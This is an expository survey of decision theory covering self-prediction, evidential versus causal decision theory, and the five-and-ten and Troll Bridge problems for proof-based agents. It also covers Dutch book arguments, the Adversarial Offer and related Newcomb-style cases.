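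Rabinowicz replies that someone can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. For example, a motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he might fail to swerve. Levi answers that the traveller can choose the train and the bet as a single option, and must be sure that she will carry out what she chooses. This defends his calculation of the odds, but the odds then seem to reflect her plan more than an independent prediction. Levi accepts that an agent could coherently have credences about her choice as long as she did not use them to calculate expected values, but he thinks such credences would be useless.

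Hájek objects to other steps. He argues that a person can be certain she will choose rationally without yet knowing which option is rational, and that someone who is certain she will order red wine can still order white. If he is right about the second point, an available option can have probability zero, and EDT needs conditional probabilities that are not defined as ratios of unconditional probabilities, which Hájek favors anyway.

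Spohn also argues that credences about one's options have no role in decision-making, since a person chooses the act she likes best however likely she is to choose it. Rabinowicz suggests that these credences could help her decide which options are worth her time. They can also explain why some people keep changing their minds. In Death in Damascus, a man wants to avoid Death, who has predicted which of two towns he will be in. As he leans towards one town, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there, so the other town becomes more attractive.

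Hájek adds that it would be odd for these credences to vanish when deliberation begins and return when it ends, because the agent need not have learned anything at either point. Suppose you are choosing between job offers from two universities, and one raises its salary offer by $10,000. It is natural to think you are now more likely to accept that offer, even though you are still deliberating.

James Joyce goes further and argues that agents need such credences to understand themselves as agents. In his view, becoming confident that you will decide on something can be part of deciding on it, so the belief helps to make itself true. A deliberating agent may therefore ignore evidence about what she is likely to do. Joyce agrees with Levi that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is bad reasoning, but he thinks that keeping an act's probability out of the calculation of its value is enough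 to prevent it.

Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words. Ramsey would have called Joyce's self-fulfilling belief an intention, and both accept that the agent makes something true rather than finding out whether it is true. Liu and Price also imagine a digital assistant that predicts its owner's choices from records of past purchases. If its figures count as the owner's credences, the strong thesis is trivially false.

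A question remains about how an agent may use a prediction of her own choice. In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz discusses a gambling addict who knows she has often given in to temptation. Her record is evidence that she will gamble tonight, but not a reason to gamble. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues that such cases justify some limits on using self-predictions in deliberation, but not a complete ban. An agent could accept these limits and still have a credence about her choice.

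### What the thesis would do to EDT and CDT

If the strong thesis is true, P(A) is missing even for an option the agent may well take, so V is undefined when its weights are ratios. Rabinowicz thinks EDT could still work by using conditional probabilities of outcomes given acts, without probabilities for the acts themselves.

CDT has trouble too, because credences about acts are tied to credences about anything the acts are evidence for. Consider the 99% predictor in Newcomb's problem. If p is the agent's credence that she will one-box and q is her credence that the opaque box is full, then

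q = 0.99 × p + 0.01 × (1 − p).

If q is 0.5, p must be 0.5 as well. An agent who cannot have a value for p therefore cannot have one for q, and cannot calculate U for either option. She can still see that two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever q is. But in Murder Lesion, neither of Mary's options is better in every case. Shooting has a U of −4.8 if she is certain that she will shoot and about +5.9 if she is certain that she won't. Without a credence about her choice, she cannot use CDT to decide whether to shoot. Hájek makes the general point that agents seem to need these credences to use CDT whenever their options are correlated with the facts that determine the options' results.

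Levi welcomes this problem for both theories. He argues that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem, so CDT cannot conflict with its rivals there. As he reads it, the story gives the probability of each choice given the prediction. To get the probability of each prediction given the choice, the agent needs overall probabilities for the predictions, and these imply probabilities for her choices. But Kment's version directly states how likely the prediction is to be correct given each choice. One-boxing then has a V of $990,000 even if she has no credence about what she will do, so the strong thesis alone does not remove the disagreement.

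Some philosophers hold that a deliberating agent should treat her acts as evidentially independent of the past, much as Bonanno assumed. V would then equal U, and EDT would recommend two-boxing. Arif Ahmed rejects this view, and Schwarz agrees. If a reliable predictor has foreseen that you will one-box, you are likely to one-box, even though the prediction gives you no reason to do so.

Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, argues instead that a deliberating agent can create evidence about her act that outweighs earlier correlations, and that Newcomb problems are still counterexamples to EDT. Huttegger takes a middle position: an agent's acts may provide less and less evidence about the world as she accounts for her own changing credences. EDT and CDT can then recommend the same act, and conflict only when she expects not to be fully effective in carrying out her choice.

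### The five-and-ten problem

Some researchers study idealized artificial agents that choose by proving theorems instead of assigning credences. Such an agent knows its own program and looks for proofs of sentences like "If I take this action, my payoff will be 10". The "if" is the material conditional, which is true whenever the action is not taken. An agent that can prove it will not take an action can therefore prove such a sentence for any payoff. Bonanno's assumption that every option is still open may not hold for an agent that can reason about its own program.

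In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either $5 or $10, and it should take the $10. Let P be the sentence "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". Suppose the agent first looks for a proof of P, and takes the $5 if it finds one.

1. If P is provable, the agent will find the proof and take the $5.
2. It will then get $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It will not take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well.
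4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that if a suitable system of axioms can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can prove P. The agent's axioms can prove step 4 because they can describe its program, so they can also prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. P is true, so the agent has made no logical mistake. But P is true only because the agent does not take the $10, so it is useless for judging what the $10 is worth.

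Researchers have tried to prevent this with the chicken rule. If an agent with this rule proves that it will not take an action, it immediately takes that action. If its axioms are consistent, it can never find such a proof, because taking the action would make the conclusion false. The rule is a form of forced exploration for agents that reason by proof.

### Troll Bridge

In Sam Eisenstat's Troll Bridge problem, the chicken rule is not enough. An agent can cross a bridge or stay put. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses and the agent's axioms are inconsistent. The troll is meant to punish agents that cross for a bad reason.

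| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| The agent crosses safely | +10 |
| The agent stays | 0 |
| The agent crosses and the troll blows up the bridge | −10 |

The agent uses standard axioms of arithmetic, which we can assume are consistent, so crossing would be safe. It follows the chicken rule and otherwise takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. It can easily prove that staying has a payoff of 0.

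Let B be the sentence "If the agent crosses, its payoff is −10". The agent can reason as follows.

1. Suppose that B is provable, and that the agent crosses.
2. According to its program, it must have crossed either because it proved that it would not cross, and so applied the chicken rule, or because it proved that crossing pays more than 0.
3. In the first case, the axioms prove that it does not cross. In the second, they prove that crossing pays more than 0 and also, by B, that crossing pays −10. The two can both be true only if it does not cross, so the axioms again prove that it does not cross.
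4. But it does cross, and the axioms can prove this by following its program step by step. They therefore prove a contradiction.
5. Since the axioms are inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
6. Therefore, if B is provable, B is true.

By Löb's theorem, B is provable. The agent finds the proof, compares −10 with 0, and stays.

Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* stresses that the agent refuses to cross however confident it is that its axioms are consistent. Its inability to prove their consistency doesn't by itself justify staying. If the agent simply gave inconsistency a probability r, crossing would be worth 10 × (1 − r) − 10 × r, which is positive whenever r is below one half.

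The argument also applies to agents that use probabilities, provided they become certain of whatever they prove. Once such an agent has proved B, it assigns probability zero to crossing and getting anything other than −10. If it still gives crossing a positive probability, the ratio formula makes V(crossing) equal to −10. This is why Demski treats Troll Bridge as a problem for EDT. Agents that learn only by trial and error can avoid the problem. If a troll punishes only random exploration, an agent that starts out believing crossing is good will cross on purpose, get +10 and keep crossing.

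### Equal values that do not come from the same calculation

Demski thinks that counterfactual expected values should equal conditional ones in practice, partly because of a betting argument against agents for whom the two differ. But he does not want an agent to calculate counterfactual values from conditional ones. He wants the two to match in situations that really arise, but to be free to differ in purely hypothetical ones.

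Suppose an agent gives crossing a counterfactual value of +10 and staying a value of 0, and acts on these values. In step 1 of the Troll Bridge argument, we suppose that B is provable. This would lower the conditional value of crossing but need not change the counterfactual value. The agent could then cross because it thought crossing was worth +10, a reason that step 2 leaves out. We therefore cannot conclude that its axioms are inconsistent or that the troll blows up the bridge. Without that conclusion, Löb's theorem does not apply and B has no proof, so the conditional value of crossing can also be +10.

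A troll could blow up the bridge whenever an agent's reason for crossing is that its counterfactual expected value differs from its conditional one. Demski replies that this troll would punish everyone who doesn't decide as EDT does. Since EDT doesn't cross, it would be obvious that nobody should, and no puzzle would remain.

It is harder to explain why conditional and counterfactual expected values should match. Demski considers an agent in a repeated Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where the small box contains $1 and the big box contains either $10 or nothing. Under a causal hypothesis, if the agent's credence in one-boxing is p, one-boxing is worth 10p and two-boxing is worth 1 + 10p. Under a rival hypothesis, one-boxing is worth 10 and two-boxing is worth 1. Suppose the agent one-boxes and finds $10. By Demski's axiom for testing counterfactuals, the value of one-boxing must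 now be 10. But an agent that mostly believes the causal hypothesis will conclude that two-boxing would have paid $11. The agent cannot test this belief, so it may last forever, even though the agent's conditional value for two-boxing is 1.

One possible solution is to let the agent learn from conditional bets, which return everyone's money if the condition is false. When the agent one-boxes, bets about two-boxing are cancelled, so someone who predicted that two-boxing would pay $1 loses nothing. Each hypothesis is tested only on the action the agent takes, and the rival hypothesis is right every time.

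However, conditional bets usually consist of several ordinary bets, and these would respond to a proof of B in the same way as V. Demski would need conditional bets that did not respond to such proofs, which would mean rejecting the ratio formula even when P(A) is above zero. Rényi and Popper did not go that far, and Demski knows of no philosopher who has. He acknowledges that he has not constructed a working theory, either with conditional bets or by adding further rules for counterfactuals.

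One could also object that the agents in Troll Bridge are too unlike real ones to matter. A single contradiction among an agent's axioms would let it prove anything, and no human being has perfectly consistent beliefs. Demski answers that proof-based agents are only a model, and that their axioms could describe inconsistent credences without being inconsistent themselves. But the argument does require an agent that becomes certain of whatever it proves. An agent that doesn't always do so might cross the bridge. Demski doesn't claim that such an agent would be defective, but he objects that it would be making an unprincipled exception, since in other situations tying its credences more closely to its proofs would improve its beliefs.

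## Can an agent lose money if its two values differ?

Demski's betting argument for equal values is a Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to an agent, that together guarantee it a loss. In an example from Mahtani's *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, someone has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation. She will pay £0.60 for a bet that returns £1 if the claim is true, and £0.50 for a bet that returns £1 if it is false. Buying both costs her £1.10 and returns £1 either way, so she loses £0.10.

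Philosophers use such examples to argue that credences should obey the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes the usual strategy, in which a bookmaker buys whatever the agent prices too low and sells whatever the agent prices too high. The bookmaker needs to know the agent's prices, but doesn't need to know more about the world than the agent does.

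### Pricing one bet twice

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.2 that it will do action *a*, which has a conditional expected value of 10 and a counterfactual expected value of 4. Just before the choice, a bookmaker offers a bet that pays u − 4 if the agent does *a*, where u is the utility of the outcome excluding bets. If u is less than 4, the agent pays the difference. If the agent does anything else, the bet pays nothing.

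At this stage the agent treats its own action like any other uncertain event, so it uses conditional expectations. The bet is worth

0.2 × (10 − 4) = 1.2,

and the agent buys it for 1.

While the agent is choosing, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for 0.5. The agent can now combine each action with either keeping the bet or selling it, and an agent that follows CDT compares these options by counterfactual expected value. If it were to do *a*, it would expect a utility of 4, so keeping the bet would add 4 − 4 = 0, while selling would add 0.5. If it were to do anything else, the bet would pay nothing, and selling would again add 0.5. The agent therefore sells the bet whichever action it takes. It paid 1 for the bet and gets 0.5 back, so it is certain to lose 0.5.

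The bookmaker could sell the bet for slightly less than 1.2 and buy it back for almost nothing, gaining nearly 1.2. In general, the bet is worth P(a) × |V(a) − U(a)| in advance and nothing during the choice. If U(a) is the larger value, the bookmaker reverses the bet so that it pays U(a) − u. The traveller with a knack for picking clear mornings can lose money in the same way if she follows CDT. Her bus has a V of 88 and a U of 58, so if her credence in taking it is 0.2, she will value the bet at 6 beforehand and at nothing while she chooses.

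### What the argument assumes

The argument requires the action to have a positive probability. If P(a) were zero, the bet would be worth nothing in advance and the agent would not pay for it. Demski tried to extend the argument by paying the agent to accept a bet on such an action and then charging it to cancel. This doesn't guarantee a loss, because an agent that does something else can keep the payment and ignore the bet. The possible loss also shrinks with the action's probability. At a probability of 0.001, the bookmaker in the example could take at most 0.006. Demski suggests that agents with limited reasoning ability might therefore tolerate larger gaps for actions they are unlikely to take.

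The bets must also not change the agent's behaviour. One reader suggested that buying the bet might change how likely the agent is to do *a*. Another raised the case of the robot that would go right only if a cosmic ray hit it. To profit from the robot's beliefs about the right-hand path, a bookmaker might offer it 12 for going right unharmed. But then going right would be its best option, so doing it would no longer be a sign of a ray. Demski answers both objections by making the bets so small that they cannot outweigh the agent's other reasons unless two actions are exactly tied. He concedes that this is not fully convincing, since different laws of probability might apply to events an agent can influence, although he doesn't know what those laws would be.

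Finally, the agent must learn nothing relevant between the two offers, because someone who cancels a bet in response to news has not necessarily made a mistake.

An agent can lose money even if it foresees that it will sell for 0.5 what it buys for 1. It would refuse the first bet if the second offer depended on accepting it, so the bookmaker makes the second offer either way, as in Demski's earlier *Dutch-Booking CDT*. The bookmaker offers the agent 0.5 for a promise to pay u − 4 if the agent does *a*. Beforehand, the agent expects to accept this offer and to lose 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 by it. Buying the first bet for 1 raises the agent's expected total by 0.2, so it buys. The two bets then cancel, leaving a certain loss of 0.5.

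### Objections and replies

Alex Mennen asked where the positive probabilities come from if the agent chooses deterministically. Suppose they come from forced exploration: the agent takes every action with some small probability and chooses only which action gets the remaining probability. It buys the bet on *a*, decides on another action *b*, and sells the bet as part of doing *b*. Selling is sensible because the bet pays nothing if the agent does *b*. If the agent instead does *a* at random, it does not sell, so it still holds the bet in the one case where the bet matters and does not lose for certain.

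Demski replied that CDT is supposed to advise all agents, including those that explore at random. When such an agent evaluates *a*, CDT ranks "do *a* and sell" above "do *a* and keep the bet", so it recommends a losing combination even if the agent's program never carries it out. This answers Mennen only by turning the objection into a criticism of CDT's advice, since the bookmaker makes no certain profit from the exploring agent.

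Mennen also considered an agent that is unsure what it will do only because it expects more information, which may change its values before it acts. A bet that uses today's value of 4 may not be worth zero tomorrow, so the agent may have no reason to sell. If the bet uses whatever the value will be tomorrow, the agent can foresee that the bet will pay only if it takes an action it then considers worse, so it will not buy. The argument therefore works best for an agent that is uncertain because it has not finished thinking.

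If an agent is certain what it will do, Demski's argument applies only to that action, and a supporter of CDT can accept that U equals V for it. Demski concedes this limit but replies that real agents are seldom so certain, and that philosophers judge decision theories by the advice they give to all sorts of agents. Supporters of CDT do this themselves when they criticize EDT with cases about smokers whose genes influence their choices, even though someone who strictly followed either theory might never be in that position.

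Another objection is that the agent is right to change its mind, because at the second stage it considers *a* on the assumption that it does *a*. Demski answers that considering an action is not the same as learning that one will take it. Even if it were, the agent sells no matter which action it considers. It can be sensible to buy travel insurance and cancel it if the trip falls through, but not to buy a policy one would cancel whatever happened.

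A commenter proposed that CDT is a rule for choosing, not for forming beliefs. On this view, the agent uses the figure of 4 to choose but never believes that *a* will bring it 4. The argument still works, because the agent sells the bet as part of its choice. The agent has to act on the figure of 4 only then, and Demski assumes that it uses its ordinary credences when it bets in advance. The distinction explains how one agent can have two prices for the same bet, but it doesn't prevent the loss.

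### Why the argument does not favour EDT

The agent loses because it uses both 10 and 4. It would be safe from this bookmaker if both values were 10 or both were 4. Bonanno's restriction on treating acts as evidence, for example, changes V to match U, so an agent whose values are equal can still two-box.

Demski prefers to change U to match V, but because of Troll Bridge he does not present the Dutch book argument as a case for EDT. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he adds that Sam Eisenstat, who had defended a much more permissive theory of counterfactuals, came to accept the argument.

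How much weight the equality of the two values deserves depends on one's view of bets spread over time. Mahtani accepts Dutch book arguments for the laws of probability but rejects the one for Reflection, a principle that links an agent's present credences to those it expects to have later. A supporter of CDT could similarly deny that the agent's two prices must match, because one is for a bet on an event and the other for part of a choice.

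### The Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, described a scenario with a single choice. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both think her prediction is accurate with probability 0.75. The buyer cares only about his expected winnings and cannot randomize his choice in a way she can't predict.

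| Seller's prediction | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| He buys Box 1 | $0 | $3 |
| He buys Box 2 | $3 | $0 |
| He buys neither | $3 | $3 |

Given that he buys a particular box, the probability that it contains money is 0.25. Its conditional expected value is therefore

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25,

and EDT tells him to buy nothing.

For CDT, let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his credences that she predicted Box 1, Box 2 and neither. His credence that Box 1 contains money is p₀ + p₂, and his credence that Box 2 does is p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is at least one half. That box has a counterfactual expected value of at least

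0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

Under CDT, he should therefore buy a box, whatever his credences are. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty.

The seller can profit even if only 55% of her predictions are right. If she put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3, the buyer would still expect to gain at least $0.05 from one of them, and the seller would make about $0.055 per sale. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that people are often predictable even when it hurts them. A program that plays rock-paper-scissors online had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, out of about 2.2 million.

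A supporter of CDT can question what the $0.25 loss means, because it is an average calculated with conditional probabilities, which CDT tells agents not to use when choosing. Oesterheld and Conitzer anticipate this objection by adding an earlier choice that makes the loss certain.

### Paying to avoid the offer

In this version the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel the offer if he pays her $0.20. He cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

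He could refuse on both days and lose nothing. But he knows that he follows CDT and will buy a box on Tuesday. On Monday he treats that purchase as a future event like any other, so he expects it to cost him $0.25 on average. Under CDT, he should therefore pay the $0.20. The same is true under any other theory if he expects to follow CDT on Tuesday, so the loss comes from the later choice.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's setup, a third party makes the prediction and fills the boxes, and the seller never looks inside them, so the seller's profit does not come from inside information.

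Followers of both CDT and EDT can prefer one choice in advance and another when the time comes. Before a predictor examines her, a follower of CDT would pay to commit herself to one-boxing, although she will want to two-box later. A follower of EDT behaves similarly if both boxes are transparent. In the first case the agent loses her influence over the contents before she chooses, and in the second she sees them. Nothing comparable happens to the buyer between Monday and Tuesday, so Oesterheld and Conitzer consider his inconsistency much harder to defend.

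*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) derives a guaranteed loss in a different way. It uses the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines whether someone wakes once or twice, with no memory of any earlier waking. "Thirders" think her credence in heads on waking should be one third, and "halfers" think it should be one half. There was already a Dutch book against halfers who follow CDT, and the paper constructs one against thirders who follow it. The paper argues that the loss arises because CDT lets an agent's decision depend on the values of outcomes she knows to be impossible.

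### Changing CDT without giving up two-boxing

The buyer could choose a box by tossing a coin. If the seller cannot predict the toss, each box has an even chance of containing money, and the buyer makes a profit on average. But CDT never strictly prefers a coin toss to the better of the two boxes, so a buyer who breaks ties alphabetically would still follow the theory and lose. The seller could also watch the buyer and empty both boxes if the buyer took out a coin. Under CDT, this bad effect would count against tossing the coin, so the buyer would go back to picking a box himself.

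Some versions of CDT permit an option only if it is ratifiable, meaning that it still has the highest counterfactual expected value once the agent is sure of choosing it. Without a coin to flip, the buyer has no ratifiable option. If he is sure he will buy one box, the other looks better, and if he is sure he will buy neither, both boxes look full, so buying one looks better.

Oesterheld and Conitzer see more promise in two other changes. On Tuesday, the buyer could follow the plan he would have committed to on Monday. He would then keep his $0.20, although this would not help if Tuesday's offer were his only choice. He could also keep more than one reasonable set of credences, such as one on which Box 1 is probably empty and another on which Box 2 is. If he judges each option by its worst expected value across these sets, he buys nothing. The same rule still recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's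 problem, because two-boxing has a fixed $1,000 advantage. So the Adversarial Offer does not force anyone to accept EDT, although Oesterheld and Conitzer call it a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT.

### Which credences should CDT use?

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, objects that this orthodox form uses the credences the buyer had before he began to deliberate. Schwarz thinks a choice should have the highest counterfactual expected value when the agent makes it. Whether the buyer settles on one of the boxes or on neither, he will want to change his mind, so he should remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer can expect a profit and has no reason to pay $0.20 on Monday. He also does better than a follower of EDT, who buys nothing.

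If the seller can foresee how the buyer's deliberation will end, there is no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box, but would understand someone who said that rationality doesn't settle what to do here. Paying $0.20 would then be a reasonable precaution for someone who expected to buy a box foolishly. This defense of CDT has a drawback, because a computer program whose code the seller has read will act predictably, and CDT may not specify what the program should do.

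The proposal would also block Demski's argument as it applies to the original agent. If the agent settles on *a*, it becomes almost certain of doing *a*, and by the collapse lemma its counterfactual value for *a* rises to about 10. The bet is then worth about 6, so the agent will not sell it for 0.5. If the agent settles on something else, it sells a bet that will pay nothing. But part of Demski's conclusion would still hold, since the two values become equal for the action the agent chooses and can differ only for actions it rejects.

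Schwarz applies the same idea to Ahmed's Psycho Insurance case. Pressing a button costs the agent $1 if a predictor foresaw it and pays her $1 otherwise. Afterwards she can bet that the prediction was accurate, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 otherwise. If she presses and then bets, she loses $0.50 in either case. Ahmed argued that CDT requires an agent to press and then bet if she thinks the predictor probably expected her to press. Schwarz replies that the agent's credence should change as she deliberates. If she settles on not pressing, she will be confident that the predictor foresaw this and expect to win $0.50 from the bet. Settling on pressing also appears to be stable, but it is worth $1 less. A version of CDT that recommends the best stable choice avoids the loss, while one that permits any stable choice may not.

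### Choosing a plan and choosing an act

In Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance, an opaque box contains $100 if a predictor expected the agent to one-box, and the other box is empty. After choosing, but before looking inside, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right.

| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet "accurate" | $125 | −$75 |
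| Take one box, bet "inaccurate" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet "accurate" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet "inaccurate" | $175 | −$25 |

The agent trusts the predictor, so she will later bet "accurate". But taking one box and betting "accurate" leaves her $50 worse off in both columns than taking two and betting "inaccurate". Taking two and betting "accurate" leaves her $50 worse off than taking one and betting "inaccurate". Ahmed argued that if two-boxers take both boxes because they would otherwise be certain to do worse, they should object to these sequences too.

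Schwarz answers in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (EDC, chs. 7 and 8) that an agent controls only her present choice. She should treat her later choice like someone else's, and she cannot now choose a better plan that requires a different later choice. Similarly, two people in a prisoner's dilemma can each do as well as possible individually and still get a worse result for both than they could have reached together.

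Being able to choose the whole plan at once can even be a disadvantage. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz adds the option of tossing a coin whose result the predictor can't foresee. An agent who had to fix both choices together would toss the coin and bet "inaccurate", receiving $75 on average. If she makes the choices separately, she can settle on one box, expect the predictor to have foreseen this, and receive $125.

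A case of Gallow's is harder to answer with this defence. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one in the cycle. A predictor has put nothing in the box it expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next box and an invoice for $100 in the remaining one. Suppose the agent picks A. If she expects to keep it, she thinks B contains $100, so swapping would gain her $40. If she expects to swap, she thinks A contains the invoice and B contains nothing, so swapping is again better by $40. According to CDT, she should therefore swap whichever box she picked. If the predictor is always right, she ends up with an empty box and loses $60, whereas a follower of EDT keeps her first box and breaks even.

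Gallow compares the agent's earlier and later selves to separate people whose individually rational choices harm them all. Schwarz doubts this diagnosis, because both selves want the largest total payoff. He thinks the case is closer to Newcomb's problem, since the predictor gives followers of CDT a first box containing a bill and followers of EDT an empty one. He still finds it odd to pay $60 to exchange whichever box the agent has just picked.

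### Risk aversion as a reply

*Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) defends CDT in the Frustrater, a case from Jack Spencer and Ian Wells that closely resembles the Adversarial Offer. An agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes. A predictor put $100 in one box if she expected the agent to take the other, or $50 in each if she expected the agent to take the envelope. At least one box always has a counterfactual expected value of $50 or more, so standard CDT never recommends the envelope, but Spencer and Wells think taking it is the rational choice.

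Solomon suggests that their intuition reflects an aversion to risk. Lara Buchak's theory allows for this by giving less weight to the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. Suppose the agent squares such probabilities, and her credences are 0.5 that the predictor expected the envelope and 0.25 for each box. A box is then worth

0.75² × $50 + 0.25² × $50 = $31.25,

which is less than the $40 in the envelope. Supporters of CDT can adopt Buchak's theory, or say that the intuition is as irrational as they take other kinds of risk aversion to be.

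Under the same rule, a box in the Adversarial Offer with an even chance of containing $3 has a net value of 0.5² × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so a risk-averse buyer might decline. However, Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer is indifferent to risk, and even a risk-averse buyer may still buy. If he becomes confident that the seller expected him to decline, he will think both boxes are probably full. At a credence of 0.8 that a box contains money, its net value is 0.8² × $3 − $1 = $0.92, so he will want to buy it. Solomon accepts a similar limit in the Frustrater, where an agent who is sure enough that the predictor expected her to take the envelope will prefer a box, however averse to risk she is.
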